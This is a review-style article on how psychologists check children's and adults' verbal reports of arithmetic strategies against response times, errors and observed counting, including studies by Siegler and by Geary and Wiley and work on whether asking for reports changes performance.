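# Checking verbal reports of arithmetic strategies against response times

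## How a strategy report can be checked against response times

A strategy report is a person's statement of how they solved a particular problem. Psychologists who study mental arithmetic collect these reports because a correct answer is little evidence of how the person reached it. A child who answers 13 to 8 + 5 may have remembered the answer, counted up to it silently, or added 2 to make 10 and then 3 more. Most researchers ask for the report just after the answer (a retrospective report), but some have people talk while they work (a concurrent report). In both cases, people may not know how they got the answer, or may describe what they think a competent adder would do. Simple arithmetic is unusually well suited to testing whether reports are accurate, because the different ways of adding two digits take measurably different times and lead to somewhat different errors. Experimenters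 can therefore compare a person's report with their response times and errors. The same question has recently come up for language models, which also describe how they add and whose internal computation researchers can partly trace.

### Three ways to add 3 and 6

One person solves 3 + 6 by retrieval, which means recalling the answer from memory without working it out. Another starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, thinking "6, 7, 8, 9", an example from *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988). Psychologists call this the min strategy, after the minimum of the two numbers. A third person uses decomposition, knowing that 4 + 6 is 10 and subtracting one. Counting and decomposition are both procedures, meaning ways of working out an answer.

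All three people answer 9, but probably not equally fast. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, used computer programs as an analogy. Several programs may solve the same problem but usually take different amounts of time, so an observer who cannot look inside them can still tell them apart by timing them. For people, the measure is response time, from when the problem appears to when they answer.

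To predict response times, Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, imagined a mental counter with two operations. It can be set to a number, which always takes the same time, and it can go up by one, which takes a fixed time per step. Five ways of adding differ only in where the counter starts. For 3 + 6, a child who starts from zero needs nine steps. Starting from the left-hand number or the smaller number takes six, and starting from the right-hand number or the larger number takes three. The right-hand and larger-number rules therefore predict the same time for 3 + 6, but they predict different times for 6 + 3, where the right-hand rule needs six steps and the larger-number rule still needs three. Such experiments therefore use a whole set of sums in both orders.

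Suppes and Groen fitted the five versions to 30 first graders' response times on sums up to 5. The version that starts from the larger number fitted best, at about 0.7 seconds per step, although the children's teachers do not seem to have taught it.

### What the slope means, and the 5% argument

Groen and Parkman (1972), in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, made the larger-number version the standard account of how young children add. In its usual form it is

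RT = a + b × (smaller number)

where RT is the response time. The constant a covers everything that takes equally long on every problem, such as reading the digits, setting the starting number and pressing the button. The slope b is the extra time for each extra unit in the smaller number and, if the child really is counting, it is the time one count takes. As Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, recount, Groen and Parkman gave first graders sums up to 5 + 4 and found a slope of 410 milliseconds (ms). A child adding 3 + 6 at that rate would take about 410 ms longer than on 2 + 7, though the answer is 9 both times. Ties such as 3 + 3 broke the pattern. Children answered them faster, and the size of the numbers seemed to make no difference, so Groen and Parkman suggested that children retrieve those.

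Adults also respond more slowly and make more errors as the numbers grow. This is called the problem-size effect, and it appears in nearly every study. But the adult slope was only about 20 ms per unit, which would mean 50 counts a second. That looked too fast for counting because people recite letters, aloud or under their breath, at about 125 ms each, or 8 a second, as Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) point out in *Automatization through Practice*.

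Groen and Parkman proposed that adults mix retrieval and counting. Suppose an adult retrieves the answer on nearly all trials (a trial is one presentation of one problem), in a time that does not depend on the numbers, and counts on the remaining proportion p. On a counting trial, each extra unit in the smaller number adds a time b. Averaged over all trials, it adds p × b, because the retrieval trials contribute nothing to the slope. If adults count on 5% of trials and, like children, take 400 ms per count, the average slope is 0.05 × 400 = 20 ms. This matches the adult figure without requiring anyone to count 50 times a second.

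The argument is clever, but the data determine only the product of p and b. Adults who counted at the recitation rate of 125 ms would produce the same slope if they counted on 16% of trials. The same ambiguity arises at the ages in between. Dewi and colleagues cite slopes of 260 ms in third grade and 120 ms in sixth grade, and note that faster counting and more frequent retrieval could both lower the slope. Sixth graders could produce a slope of 120 ms by counting at 400 ms a step on 30% of trials, or by counting at 120 ms a step on every trial.

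A counting model can fit response times well even if nobody counted. Suppes and Groen warned that a model in which the child scans a memorized table of sums could, with suitable scanning times, predict exactly the same response times as counting from the larger number (the min strategy). The psychologist Mark Ashcraft and his coworkers later proposed such a table for adults, because the square of the sum predicted adult times better than any counting measure did. Barrouillet and Thevenot find the evidence from those studies unconvincing. The first study had 12 participants, and the sum and its square correlated with each other at .966, so the data could hardly show which was the better predictor. Averaging over many trials also hides which strategy each child used on a given trial. Siegler found that children whose average times fitted the min model reported using the min strategy on only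 36% of trials.

### Sorting the trials by what people said

Strategy reports let an experimenter analyse response times separately for each strategy instead of averaging them together. The experimenter times each answer, asks immediately afterwards how the person got it, and groups the trials by reported strategy, such as counting, decomposition or retrieval. Before looking at the times in each group, the experimenter predicts what they should look like if the reports are true. Times for counting should rise steeply with the smaller number in the problem, with each extra count adding a plausible amount of time. Times for retrieval should be short and rise little. If the groups show these different patterns, the reports reflect a real difference between trials. If people were guessing or making up their reports, each group would contain much the same mixture of trials, and the groups would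 have similar response times.

Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, ran this test on 60 students and 60 people aged 60 to 82. Each person solved 40 single-digit sums without ties, speaking the answer into a microphone that stopped the timer, and then described how they had got it. One student, for instance, reported solving 7 + 2 by counting "7, 8, 9". The students' results, sorted by report, looked like this:

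| Students' report | Share of trials | Mean time | Errors | Slope per unit of the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5% | 1,703 ms | 8% | 372 ms |
| Decomposition | 7% | 1,189 ms | 7% | 83 ms |
| Retrieval | 88% | 833 ms | 2% | 25 ms |

The difference in mean times is weaker evidence than the slopes, because a student who didn't know how they had solved a problem, but noticed they had been slow, might well say "I counted". On problems that students said they solved by counting, times rose by 372 ms for every unit in the smaller number, which is close to the children's rate. It is not obvious how students guessing from a feeling of slowness could produce that pattern.

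Geary and Wiley relied on the size of the slopes because the more familiar test, finding the best predictor of response times, did not distinguish counting from retrieval. On counting trials, the smaller number and the product of the two numbers each correlated .80 with the times. In some memory models, retrieval time increases with the product, and an earlier study had put the increase at about 3 ms per unit. The students' times increased by a similar 3.2 ms per unit on retrieval trials, but by 38 ms on counting trials, which is far too much for retrieval. The 3 ms benchmark is not fully independent, though, because it came from adults whom the earlier researchers had assumed to be retrieving every answer.

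Another reason for caution is that the 372 ms figure comes from only about 120 counting trials (five percent of 2,400 student trials), spread unevenly over people and problems. An observer can often check a child's report of silent counting by watching for lip movements. Adults mostly keep their lips still, so Geary and Wiley advise caution with adult reports.

The results also raise a problem for the mixture argument. The students reported counting on 5% of trials, the figure Groen and Parkman had proposed. If counting trials produced the whole adult slope, removing them should have left a flat line, but the retrieval trials still had a slope of 25 ms. The older group reported counting on only 0.2% of trials, and their retrieval slope was also 25 ms. So either remembering takes a little longer for bigger sums, or some of the trials on which people said they just knew the answer involved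 something else. The sorted times are consistent with both explanations.

### What wrong answers can add

Errors should give a second line of evidence. Someone who counts up three from 6 and loses track will usually be off by one, answering 8 or 10. A common slip is to count the starting number as the first step ("6, 7, 8"). Someone who retrieves the wrong fact should give the answer to a related problem, such as 18 (3 × 6), which no ordinary counting slip would produce.

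A child who answers 8 to 3 + 6 may have miscounted or may have retrieved the answer to 3 + 5. Siegler's theory of how children learn sums implies even more overlap between counting errors and retrieval errors. In his computer simulation, every answer a child states, right or wrong, becomes more strongly linked to the problem. A child who has often miscounted 5 + 3 will have links from it to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8, and may later retrieve one of those wrong answers. The overlap also occurs in multiplication. Children who work out 8 × 4 by adding fours sometimes add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36, and Siegler notes that children make the same types of error when they retrieve. An answer like 18 to 3 + 6 is therefore fairly good evidence of retrieval, but an answer of 8 is little help in telling whether the child miscounted just then or retrieved a miscount from a year earlier.

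Errors are also scarce. In Groen's experiment, 37 first graders each answered 220 problems over the four days that counted, and 27 of them made fewer than ten errors. Groen added that mistakes are of little use for finding out how a child gets a sum right. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on response times.

### Two ways a report can go wrong

The sorting test provides evidence of veridicality, which is whether a report correctly describes the strategy the person used. It does not test for reactivity, which is whether having to report changes how the person solves the problem. For example, an adult who is questioned after every sum may feel that "I just knew it" is a poor answer and start counting instead. The report "I counted" is then true, and the response times will support it, but the experiment misrepresents how that adult normally adds. A person may also give a false report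 even though the questioning has not changed how they add.

To test whether reports are accurate (veridicality), the experimenter compares each report with other evidence from the same trial, such as the response time, errors or the child's lip movements. To test whether reporting changes how people solve the problems (reactivity), the experimenter compares the speed and accuracy of people who report with those of people who solve the same problems without reporting. Geary and Wiley questioned everyone after every problem, so we cannot tell from their data whether the questions changed how people added.

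Groen relied on times alone because he thought that thinking aloud might change a child's procedure and that young children's accounts might be useless or thoroughly misleading. More careful questioning, he argued, would only raise the risk of prompting them. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) timed adults first and collected the strategy reports in a separate session afterwards. This keeps the questions from affecting the times, but each report then describes a later encounter with the sum, and a person who counted in the first session may remember the answer in the second.

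### Whether people can know how they did it

An older debate about introspection underlies these checks. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behavior mostly rely on theories about what would plausibly cause it. Such explanations are sometimes right, but an outsider with the same theories could have given them.

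Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to, either at the time or very shortly afterwards. Their reports become unreliable when they have to reconstruct something they have forgotten or explain causes they never attended to. On this view, the shoppers had been asked about something they had never attended to. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to.

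A person who counts "6, 7, 8, 9" has a string of words in mind and should be able to report them if asked a second later. A person who retrieves the answer has no such words to report, and says, as Geary and Wiley's participants typically did, that they just knew or remembered it. But they would say the same if they had gone through steps too fast to notice. By Ericsson and Simon's conditions, then, "I counted" deserves more trust than "I remembered".

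## Five strategies behind one average in children's addition

Children count more often than adults and hide it less well, so their reports are easier to check, but by the mid-1980s few psychologists saw much need to check them. The min model, in which children always count up from the larger number, had predicted solution times in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and for individual children as well as groups. For *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Siegler gave kindergartners, first graders and second graders simple sums, timed them as others had done, and also asked them how they had solved each one.

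The children described five approaches: retrieving the answer, counting up from the larger number (the min strategy), counting from one (for 3 + 6, all the way from 1 to 9), decomposition, and guessing. They reported the min strategy on 36% of trials, and most children reported at least three of the five approaches. Yet the times averaged over all trials again rose in a straight line with the smaller number, and from that average alone Siegler would have concluded that children of this age consistently use the min strategy. *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* gives the usual order in which these approaches appear, with guessing first, then counting from one, then counting on, and decomposition and retrieval last. In Siegler's study, though, the same child used several in the same period rather than moving through them one at a time.

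Siegler then sorted the times by the strategy the child had reported on each trial. Where children reported the min strategy, counting up from the larger number, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in times, a better fit than in the pooled data or in earlier studies. Where they reported any other strategy, the smaller number always explained less than 40%, and other predictors did better. Siegler concluded that "the min model is wrong". The model described the min strategy well, but the assumption that children use that strategy on every problem was false.

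### How a mixture can pass for a single strategy

The invented data below show how a model could fit so well even though it was true of about a third of the trials. A group of children solves four sums, with ten trials on each. Retrieval always takes 2 seconds. The min strategy takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. Counting from one always takes 8 seconds, because all four sums come to 10 and so need ten counts.

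| Sum | Retrieval, 2 s each | Min strategy | Counting from one, 8 s each | Average of all ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 5 trials | 4 trials at 3 s | 1 trial | 3 s |
| 8 + 2 | 4 trials | 4 trials at 4 s | 2 trials | 4 s |
| 7 + 3 | 3 trials | 4 trials at 5 s | 3 trials | 5 s |
| 6 + 4 | 2 trials | 4 trials at 6 s | 4 trials | 6 s |

The children used the min strategy on only 16 of the 40 trials, but the averages in the last column are exactly what they would be if the children had used it on all 40. On the other 24 trials, the time did not depend on the smaller number. The averages still rise by one second per unit because the slow strategy gradually replaces the fast one as the smaller number grows. Anyone fitting a line to the averages would get a perfect fit and the right counting speed, but would wrongly conclude that the children used the min strategy on those 24 trials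 too.

Siegler found that the mix of strategies changes from problem to problem, as the example requires. Children retrieved most often when both numbers were small, and counted from one mainly when both were large. They used the min strategy most when the smaller number was very small and the other much larger. They used it much more on 9 + 1, for instance, than on 5 + 5, where kindergartners and first graders more often counted from one. Siegler's explanation is that starting at 9 reduces the number of counts from ten to one, while starting at 5 reduces it only from ten to five, and young children find each count harder when they start partway along the number sequence.

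His computer simulation is a less contrived demonstration. It chooses among retrieval, the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) and counting from one. The chance of each choice depends on how fast and accurate that strategy has been, both on that problem and in general. The simulation isn't programmed to use the min strategy every time, yet its solution times resemble children's.

Fitting the min model to individual children, as researchers had done, does not avoid the problem with averages, because the average for a child who uses three strategies mixes all three.

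### Subtraction and practice

Siegler returned to the problem in *Hazards of Mental Chronometry* (1989), this time using children's subtraction. In 1975 Woods, Resnick and Groen had timed second and fourth graders on 54 subtractions and inferred that children count in whichever direction is shorter. For 9 − 2 they would count down two steps from 9, and for 9 − 7 they would count up two steps from 7. The predicted time therefore depends on the number subtracted or the answer, whichever is smaller. This model allows two counting procedures, while the min model allows one, but it also assumes that children always count. If children retrieve some answers from memory, and do so more often on problems that need few counts, average times will rise with the number of counts for a reason unrelated to counting speed.

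Children also mix strategies in subtraction. In a later study, *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, 80% of the older children reported using retrieval at least once, 68% counting, 68% working from left to right, and 90% the right-to-left written method. These percentages add up to 306, so the average older child reported about three of the four strategies. For the younger children, the percentages were 44, 86, 48 and 98, which add up to 276, or nearly three strategies each. A single line fitted to such a child's response times could not describe what the child was doing.

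Averaging can also do the opposite and hide a regularity that is really there. Practice often shortens response times according to a power law,

T = B × N^(−α)

where T is the time on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first, and α governs how fast people improve. Each doubling of practice then cuts the time by the same proportion. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, had people practise artificial arithmetic problems. They began by working out the answers in several steps, and by about the 60th encounter with each problem they had switched completely to memory. The power law failed for the combined times but held within each strategy. Delaney, Reder and colleagues, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, argued the same a year later. During the switch, the average falls for two reasons at once, because people get quicker at each strategy and because they use the quicker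 strategy more often. A formula for one kind of improvement has no reason to fit the sum of both.

So the case against averaging extends beyond children and the min model, but it requires some way to sort the trials by strategy. Siegler's study relied mainly on the children's own reports to do this.

### What visible counting and errors added

Children sometimes count on their fingers or out loud, so an observer can identify these strategies without asking for a report. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication* summarizes Siegler's earlier observations of such visible strategies. Children used them more often on problems that drew more errors. Four- and five-year-olds usually retrieved the answer to 2 + 2, which they found easy, but usually used a visible strategy on 4 + 3, such as counting from one. The same relation held in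 subtraction and multiplication. These observations confirm, without relying on children's reports, that children mix strategies and that the mix shifts with difficulty, as in the invented example.

The relation concerns whole problems, however, so it cannot show which strategy a child used on a given trial. Counting itself could also produce part of the relation. If young children often lose track while counting, they will make more errors on the problems where they count, whether or not difficulty led them to count.

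Error rates seem to distinguish some strategies but not others. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, a three-year study, found that finger users' accuracy differed with their method, such as putting up fingers for both numbers or counting on from one of them. But in *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2008), second and third graders were about equally accurate when they counted and when they retrieved. At that age, error rates are little help in telling counting from retrieval, the distinction that matters most for testing reports.

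Siegler concluded from several consistent measures that children used the five strategies they reported, and used each one on the trials where they said they did. The evidence that children used all five strategies is much stronger than the evidence that they correctly reported which one they used on each trial.

### Right as a group, uncertain one by one

Some of the reports in the invented data could be false. Suppose that for each sum, children say on four trials that they counted up from the larger number, but on one of the four they actually retrieved the answer in 2 seconds. The average times for the "counted up" trials are now 2.75, 3.5, 4.25 and 5 seconds. These averages still lie on a straight line, and the smaller number still explains all their variance, although a quarter of the reports are wrong.

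The only sign of the false reports is that the slope has dropped from 1 second to 0.75. An experimenter who didn't know how fast these children really count would mistake this for somewhat quicker counting. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a stricter test, in which the response times must fit a line and its slope must match a separate measurement of silent counting speed.

A high percentage of explained variance can also arise when children use a different strategy. When a child counts from one, the solution time depends on the sum, which tends to be larger when the smaller number is larger. Across all 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9, the sum and the smaller number share about 75% of their variance. If children had counted from one on every problem at a perfectly steady pace, the smaller number would still have accounted for about 75% of the variance in their times. Siegler's 86% is therefore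 persuasive mainly because the figure stayed below 40% on the other trials, where other predictors did better.

That contrast validates the reports in aggregate, because it shows that children counted up much more often on trials where they reported doing so than on other trials. It cannot prove that a particular child counted on a particular trial, and some strategy reports are known to be false. For example, children sometimes say they counted from one after audibly starting at the larger number.

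*Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* (Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel, 2024) gives some idea of how much the time on a single trial can reveal. Behrens and colleagues reanalysed data from 200 seventh graders whom an experimenter had asked, after each of 36 single-digit sums, how they got the answer. The students reported counting up from the larger number on 1,786 of 6,855 correct trials (about 26%), though one might expect students that age to recall the answers from memory. The model treated the time for each count as random, so problems with more counts have longer and more variable times. Behrens and colleagues estimated an average of 0.43 seconds per count, plus 1.72 seconds for everything else. That is close to the 0.41 seconds per count that Groen and Parkman found in first graders, and to the 0.37 seconds on the trials where Geary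 and Wiley's students reported counting.

The agreement is encouraging, although Behrens and colleagues took the reports as given and fitted only the counting trials. Their estimates also show that a single response time is a weak check on a report. With their group averages, a sum whose smaller number is 5 should take about 3.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds, which is longer than three counts take. On three trials with a smaller number of 5, one student reported counting, and the times ranged from 1.8 to 4.8 seconds. A time of 3 seconds on such a problem could come from counting two or three steps as easily as from counting five.

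Some trials may also involve more than one strategy, so a single label would not fully describe them. In Siegler's simulation, a retrieval attempt produces an answer only if the link between problem and answer is strong enough. Otherwise, the program selects a strategy again and may end up counting. If children work the same way, they sometimes try to remember the answer, fail, and then count. A child who says "I counted" after such a trial fairly reports how they got the answer but leaves out the failed attempt, which also took time.

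### Whether children infer the strategy from the effort

The children in Siegler's study, like Geary and Wiley's students, might have picked a description to match how slow or hard a problem felt, without remembering what they did.

Children inferring their strategy from how long they took could explain why average times differ between reported strategies, but it less easily explains how closely the times fit the smaller number. A child judging by slowness alone would report the same strategy for a slow retrieval, a long count from 1 and a short count from 7. Times for that reported strategy should then follow the smaller number less closely than the pooled times do, because they would exclude the quick answers on easy problems that helped produce the pooled slope. Siegler found a closer fit. To produce his result by inference, a child would need to tell one slow method from another by feel.

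Wu and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison, because they checked reports trial by trial against what an observer saw. They gave 59 second and third graders 24 sums each, with numbers from 2 to 19 and no ties. The experimenter noted any use of fingers, lip movement or audible counting, and asked for the strategy immediately after the answer. Agreement between the children's reports and the observations reached a kappa of .948. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.)

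They then tested how well response time alone could separate counting from retrieval. The best single cutoff was 3.66 seconds. Classifying slower trials as counting and faster ones as retrieval was correct for 78.7% of the counting trials and 72.1% of the retrieval trials. Counting and retrieval were about equally common, so a child who used only this cutoff would have been right about three times in four, a kappa of only about .5. Children may judge slowness against their own usual pace, which would do better than one cutoff for everyone, but it seems unlikely to raise kappa from .5 to .948.

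Response times separated counting from retrieval less well for low-achieving children than for other children, apparently because the low achievers' times varied more and their retrieval was slow. If children inferred their strategies from how long they took to answer, the low achievers' reports should also have been worse, but their kappa was .954, compared with .944 for typical achievers.

The .948 somewhat overstates the accuracy of the reports. The same experimenter watched the child and then heard the report, so the two records were not fully independent. The instructions told children that they could count on their fingers, count verbally or "just remember the answer", which gave them the vocabulary in advance. Wu and colleagues also removed guesses and unclear cases. Agreement between coders, which many studies give as a measure of reliability, is even weaker evidence of accuracy.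 In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, two experimenters coded children's strategies from video and agreed 94% of the time, but both saw the same behavior and heard the same report. If a child had misdescribed a silent strategy, both coders could have made the same mistake.

When Wu and colleagues found disagreements, it was most often because the child claimed to have remembered the answer but the experimenter had seen fingers fluttering or lips moving. If a child counts silently, with no visible sign, and then says "I remembered", the observer can't detect the mistake and the trial is recorded as an agreement. About 28% of the retrieval trials in the study took longer than the 3.66-second cutoff. Slow remembering could account for all of them, but so could a failed attempt to remember followed by a quick silent count, and neither response times nor observation can distinguish the two.

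## Whether asking children for a report changes what they do

Siegler, like Wu and colleagues, asked children how they solved each problem, so the children soon expected the question. Expecting it may have led them to count more than they would in an ordinary lesson, and even accurate reports cannot show whether it did. To find out, researchers need a group of children who solve the problems without being asked how.

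### What a silent group can show

Robinson, who wrote the doctoral thesis *Verbal report validity and children's subtraction* (1999), published a study in 2001 comparing children who reported on their subtraction with children who did not. The children, in grades 1, 3 and 5, gave either no report, a retrospective report after each answer, or a concurrent report while working.

Comparing the reporting groups with the silent group tests for reactivity, which is whether asking for a report changes what children do. Testing veridicality, or whether the reports are accurate, requires comparing response times within the reporting groups. A child who solves 9 − 7 by counting up from 7 needs two counts, while one who counts down from 9 needs seven. At 0.4 seconds a count, the child who reports counting down should take about two seconds longer. Children's errors can also be used to check their reports.

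Robinson found no difference in third graders' response times between the silent and retrospective conditions. Barrouillet, Mignon and Thevenot (2008), in *Strategies in subtraction problem solving in children*, took this as a sign that retrospective reports do not interfere with third graders' choice of subtraction strategy, which was one of their reasons for studying that grade. They drew no such conclusion about first or fifth graders, or about concurrent reports.

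Equal average times suggest, but don't quite establish, that the children chose the same strategies. Suppose children working silently retrieve half the answers in 2 seconds each and count out the other half in 6, for an average of 4 seconds. Children who expect a question might retrieve only a fifth of the answers but count faster, in 4.5 seconds, because an adult is paying attention. Their average would also be 4 seconds. An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but a partial one could easily hide a real change in strategy in a small study.

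Nobody knows which strategies the silent children used, because nobody asked them. *Fast and slow strategies in multiplication* (2018) explores a possible solution, a statistical model that tries to separate children's fast, retrieved answers from slower, computed ones using response times alone. Applying such a model to a silent group and a reporting group might show whether their mix of strategies differed. The model would have to be more accurate than a simple response-time cutoff, which misclassified about one trial in four in Wu and colleagues' data.

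Robinson's low retrieval rates are weak evidence of reactivity, because retrieval rates vary widely between studies. Even fifth graders reported retrieval on at most 37% of very easy subtractions, in which they took 1, 2 or 3 from a number between 5 and 9, whereas Siegler had found retrieval on 58% of small subtractions among five- and six-year-olds. The questioning may have put Robinson's children off relying on memory, but retrieval rates also depend on what researchers count as retrieval. A child can solve 8 − 5 by remembering that 5 + 3 is 8, which Barrouillet and colleagues treated as a separate strategy. They cite one study of adults that counted both strategies as retrieval and found it on 97% of easy subtractions, while two others found 82% and 73%.

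Barrouillet and colleagues asked children how they had solved each problem without suggesting an answer. Each of their 48 third graders solved about 40 subtractions. When the child spoke the answer, the problem disappeared and a picture of a character thinking, with a question mark overhead, appeared as the cue to explain. The experimenter recorded an answer as retrieved from memory only if the child said so and showed no sign of counting, such as whispering or moving their fingers. This should catch some false claims of remembering. But because every child saw the picture, the study cannot show whether expecting it changed how they subtracted.

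### Third graders' accounts of multiplication

*Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* (Reed, Stevenson and colleagues, 2015) examines whether children's reports of their strategies are accurate. The 106 children, from mainstream Dutch primary schools, solved simple multiplications and afterwards explained how. Earlier research had established how response times, accuracy, errors and strategy choices are usually related. If the reports are accurate, they should predict the children's performance in line with those patterns. For instance, a child who says they worked out 4 × 8 by adding eights should take longer than one who says they remembered it.

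That test can mislead if it ignores differences between children. Strong pupils might answer every problem in 2 seconds and always say they remembered, while weaker pupils take 5 seconds and always say they added. Reports of remembering would then go with fast answers even if every pupil had used the same strategy throughout. Reed and colleagues therefore took account of each child's mathematical ability, verbal ability and speed at decoding written words, as well as the characteristics of each problem. This let them test whether reported strategies predicted response times beyond what these differences between children and problems explained.

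The reports were "largely consistent" with the known patterns, and Reed and colleagues concluded that they are good enough for assessing how children multiply. The result extends Siegler's finding about addition to multiplication, with better control for differences between children. Like his, it supports the reports overall rather than each one individually, because an occasional false report would barely affect it. Because all 106 children reported, the study cannot show whether they would have multiplied the same way if they had not expected to be asked.

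### Adults who added less accurately while talking

The best-documented case of interference in mental addition comes from adults. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989), 24 students worked through four kinds of problem, each under a different reporting condition. In the addition task, they added three three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 586 + 298, in their heads. They had to work from the right-hand column to the left without going back, and the experimenters tracked their eyes to make sure they did.

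Students who thought aloud got 14 percentage points fewer of these sums right than students who worked silently. On the sums they got right, they took only 7% longer (15.9 seconds against 14.8), a difference that was not statistically reliable. Similar response times therefore do not rule out a change in accuracy, which is a reason for caution about Robinson's third graders too.

Since the instructions fixed the order of the columns, the students could not have switched to a different overall method. They more likely lost track, because someone adding three long numbers has to remember the digits already found and the number to carry while adding the next column, and talking competes for the same attention. Russo and colleagues thought this explanation plausible but called it speculative.

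Talking had the opposite effect when students chose between two gambles. They had to pick the one with the higher average payoff. For example, a 54% chance of winning $4.30 is worth about $2.32 on average, while a 32% chance of winning $6.90 is worth about $2.21. Thinking aloud raised students' accuracy by 20 percentage points and made them 22% slower. Russo and colleagues suggest that students working silently may have taken shortcuts to avoid the tedious multiplication, and that students with a listener took more care. If so, this kind of reactivity matters most for strategy reports, because students who talk may accurately describe multiplication that they would have done less of in silence.

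These figures come from a small experiment. Each student did each task under only one condition, so the addition comparison is between six students who thought aloud and six others who worked silently. Each of them solved 45 test problems, giving 270 answers per group, and the analysis adjusted for differences between students. Still, with six people in a group, one or two who found talking especially distracting could account for a good part of the 14 points.

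### Talking during the problem or afterwards

Asking for a report after the answer avoids the distraction of talking while solving, but it can still affect accuracy. When Russo and colleagues' students reported only after answering, their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as when they thought aloud. The students knew a report was due, and Russo and colleagues suggest that they may have tried harder, learned from reviewing each problem, or memorized a few steps to have something to report. Memorizing steps would be particularly disruptive in a long addition, which already strains memory.

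A delay also gives people time to forget. Russo and colleagues counted the statements in each report and compared the thinking-aloud condition with three kinds of retrospective report. Students saw only their own answer, or the original problem, or the problem with a replay of where their eyes had moved. For addition, the average numbers of statements per problem were:

| When students reported, and what they saw | Early steps | Later steps | All statements |
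|---|---|---|---|
| While adding | 3.6 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| Afterwards, with their answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Afterwards, with the problem | 5.2 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| Afterwards, with the problem and their eye movements | 2.4 | 0.9 | 11.7 |

Students who saw only their answer mentioned few of the early steps, presumably because they had forgotten them. Students who saw the problem again mentioned more early steps than students who talked as they worked. Russo and colleagues suspect that the students who saw the problem again reconstructed some of these steps by looking at the digits and working out what they must have done. This is easy to do with addition, because anyone who knows the standard method can give a convincing account of using it.

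The comparison treats the reports given during the addition as the standard, but students busy adding may have left steps out. If so, some of the extra steps reported afterwards were real. Only about three students contributed to each of the second and third rows, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between them.

A child who has just solved 8 − 5 is less likely to forget how they did it than a child who has solved a long addition, because there are few steps and the question comes within a second or two. Reconstruction is harder to prevent. Barrouillet and colleagues removed the problem before the child explained, but a child can easily remember "8 − 5" and work out how one might solve it. It is also easier to invent a whole plausible solution for a short subtraction than for a long addition.

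Researchers can also ask the same person for both kinds of report and see whether they agree. In *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models* (Wang, 2011), 71 students in their last year of school gave both kinds of report on 15 multiple-choice questions from a mathematics examination. Higher-achieving students gave more consistent reports than moderate achievers. However, consistent reports may still be inaccurate, because a student who has just described a solution aloud can repeat the description without recalling the solution, and a mistake in the first report may reappear in the second.

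### Why some studies found interference

The contrast between Robinson's third graders and Russo and colleagues' adult students partly reflects their different tasks. The children had little to keep in mind during a single subtraction, and in the condition that showed no effect they spoke only after answering. The adults had to remember several digits for about 15 seconds, and some of them talked throughout. The addition result fits Ericsson and Simon's earlier warning that talking would disrupt tasks that strain short-term memory.

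Their theory predicted the results less well for other tasks in the same experiment. Giving a report changed accuracy more when people chose between gambles than when they did addition, although the theory predicted no effect on gambles because people can readily put the numbers into words. Reporting did not reliably change accuracy or response times on picture puzzles, although the theory predicted that it could, because students had to translate shapes into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot yet predict which tasks reporting will affect, and should include a silent group and compare both speed and accuracy.

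Researchers were also more likely to find reactivity when they set out to test for it. Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier studies of thinking aloud. Four of the seven designed to test for reactivity found at least a weak effect, usually slower work. None of the seven that checked only in passing found any. Those seven are weak evidence that thinking aloud has no effect, because they were generally smaller and some reported only speed or only accuracy.

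The effect of age is harder to assess, because no one has given first graders and adults the same task under the same conditions. Researchers who doubt strategy reports often cite Cooney and Ladd's 1992 study of how reporting methods influence children's mental computation. Having to talk might disrupt young children more, since each count already takes effort. But a six-year-old who already counts aloud does little extra when thinking aloud. Fluency may matter more than age itself, since *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is* (Smith-Chant and LeFevre, 2003) found that instructions influenced less fluent adults the most.

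Some studies without a silent group are also cited as reassuring. In *Verification of Multiplication Facts*, people judged whether a given product was correct and then described how they had decided. Their times and errors followed much the same pattern as in an earlier study by another researcher, so reporting had apparently not changed the task much. But comparing two studies can miss a modest effect, because the participants and testing conditions may also differ.

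More recent work has tested a less demanding kind of self-report. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance* followed more than 700 primary school children over three years and found that asking how confident they were did not change their scores in mathematics or Chinese. But children can rate their confidence without recalling how they solved a problem, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of asking them to explain their steps.

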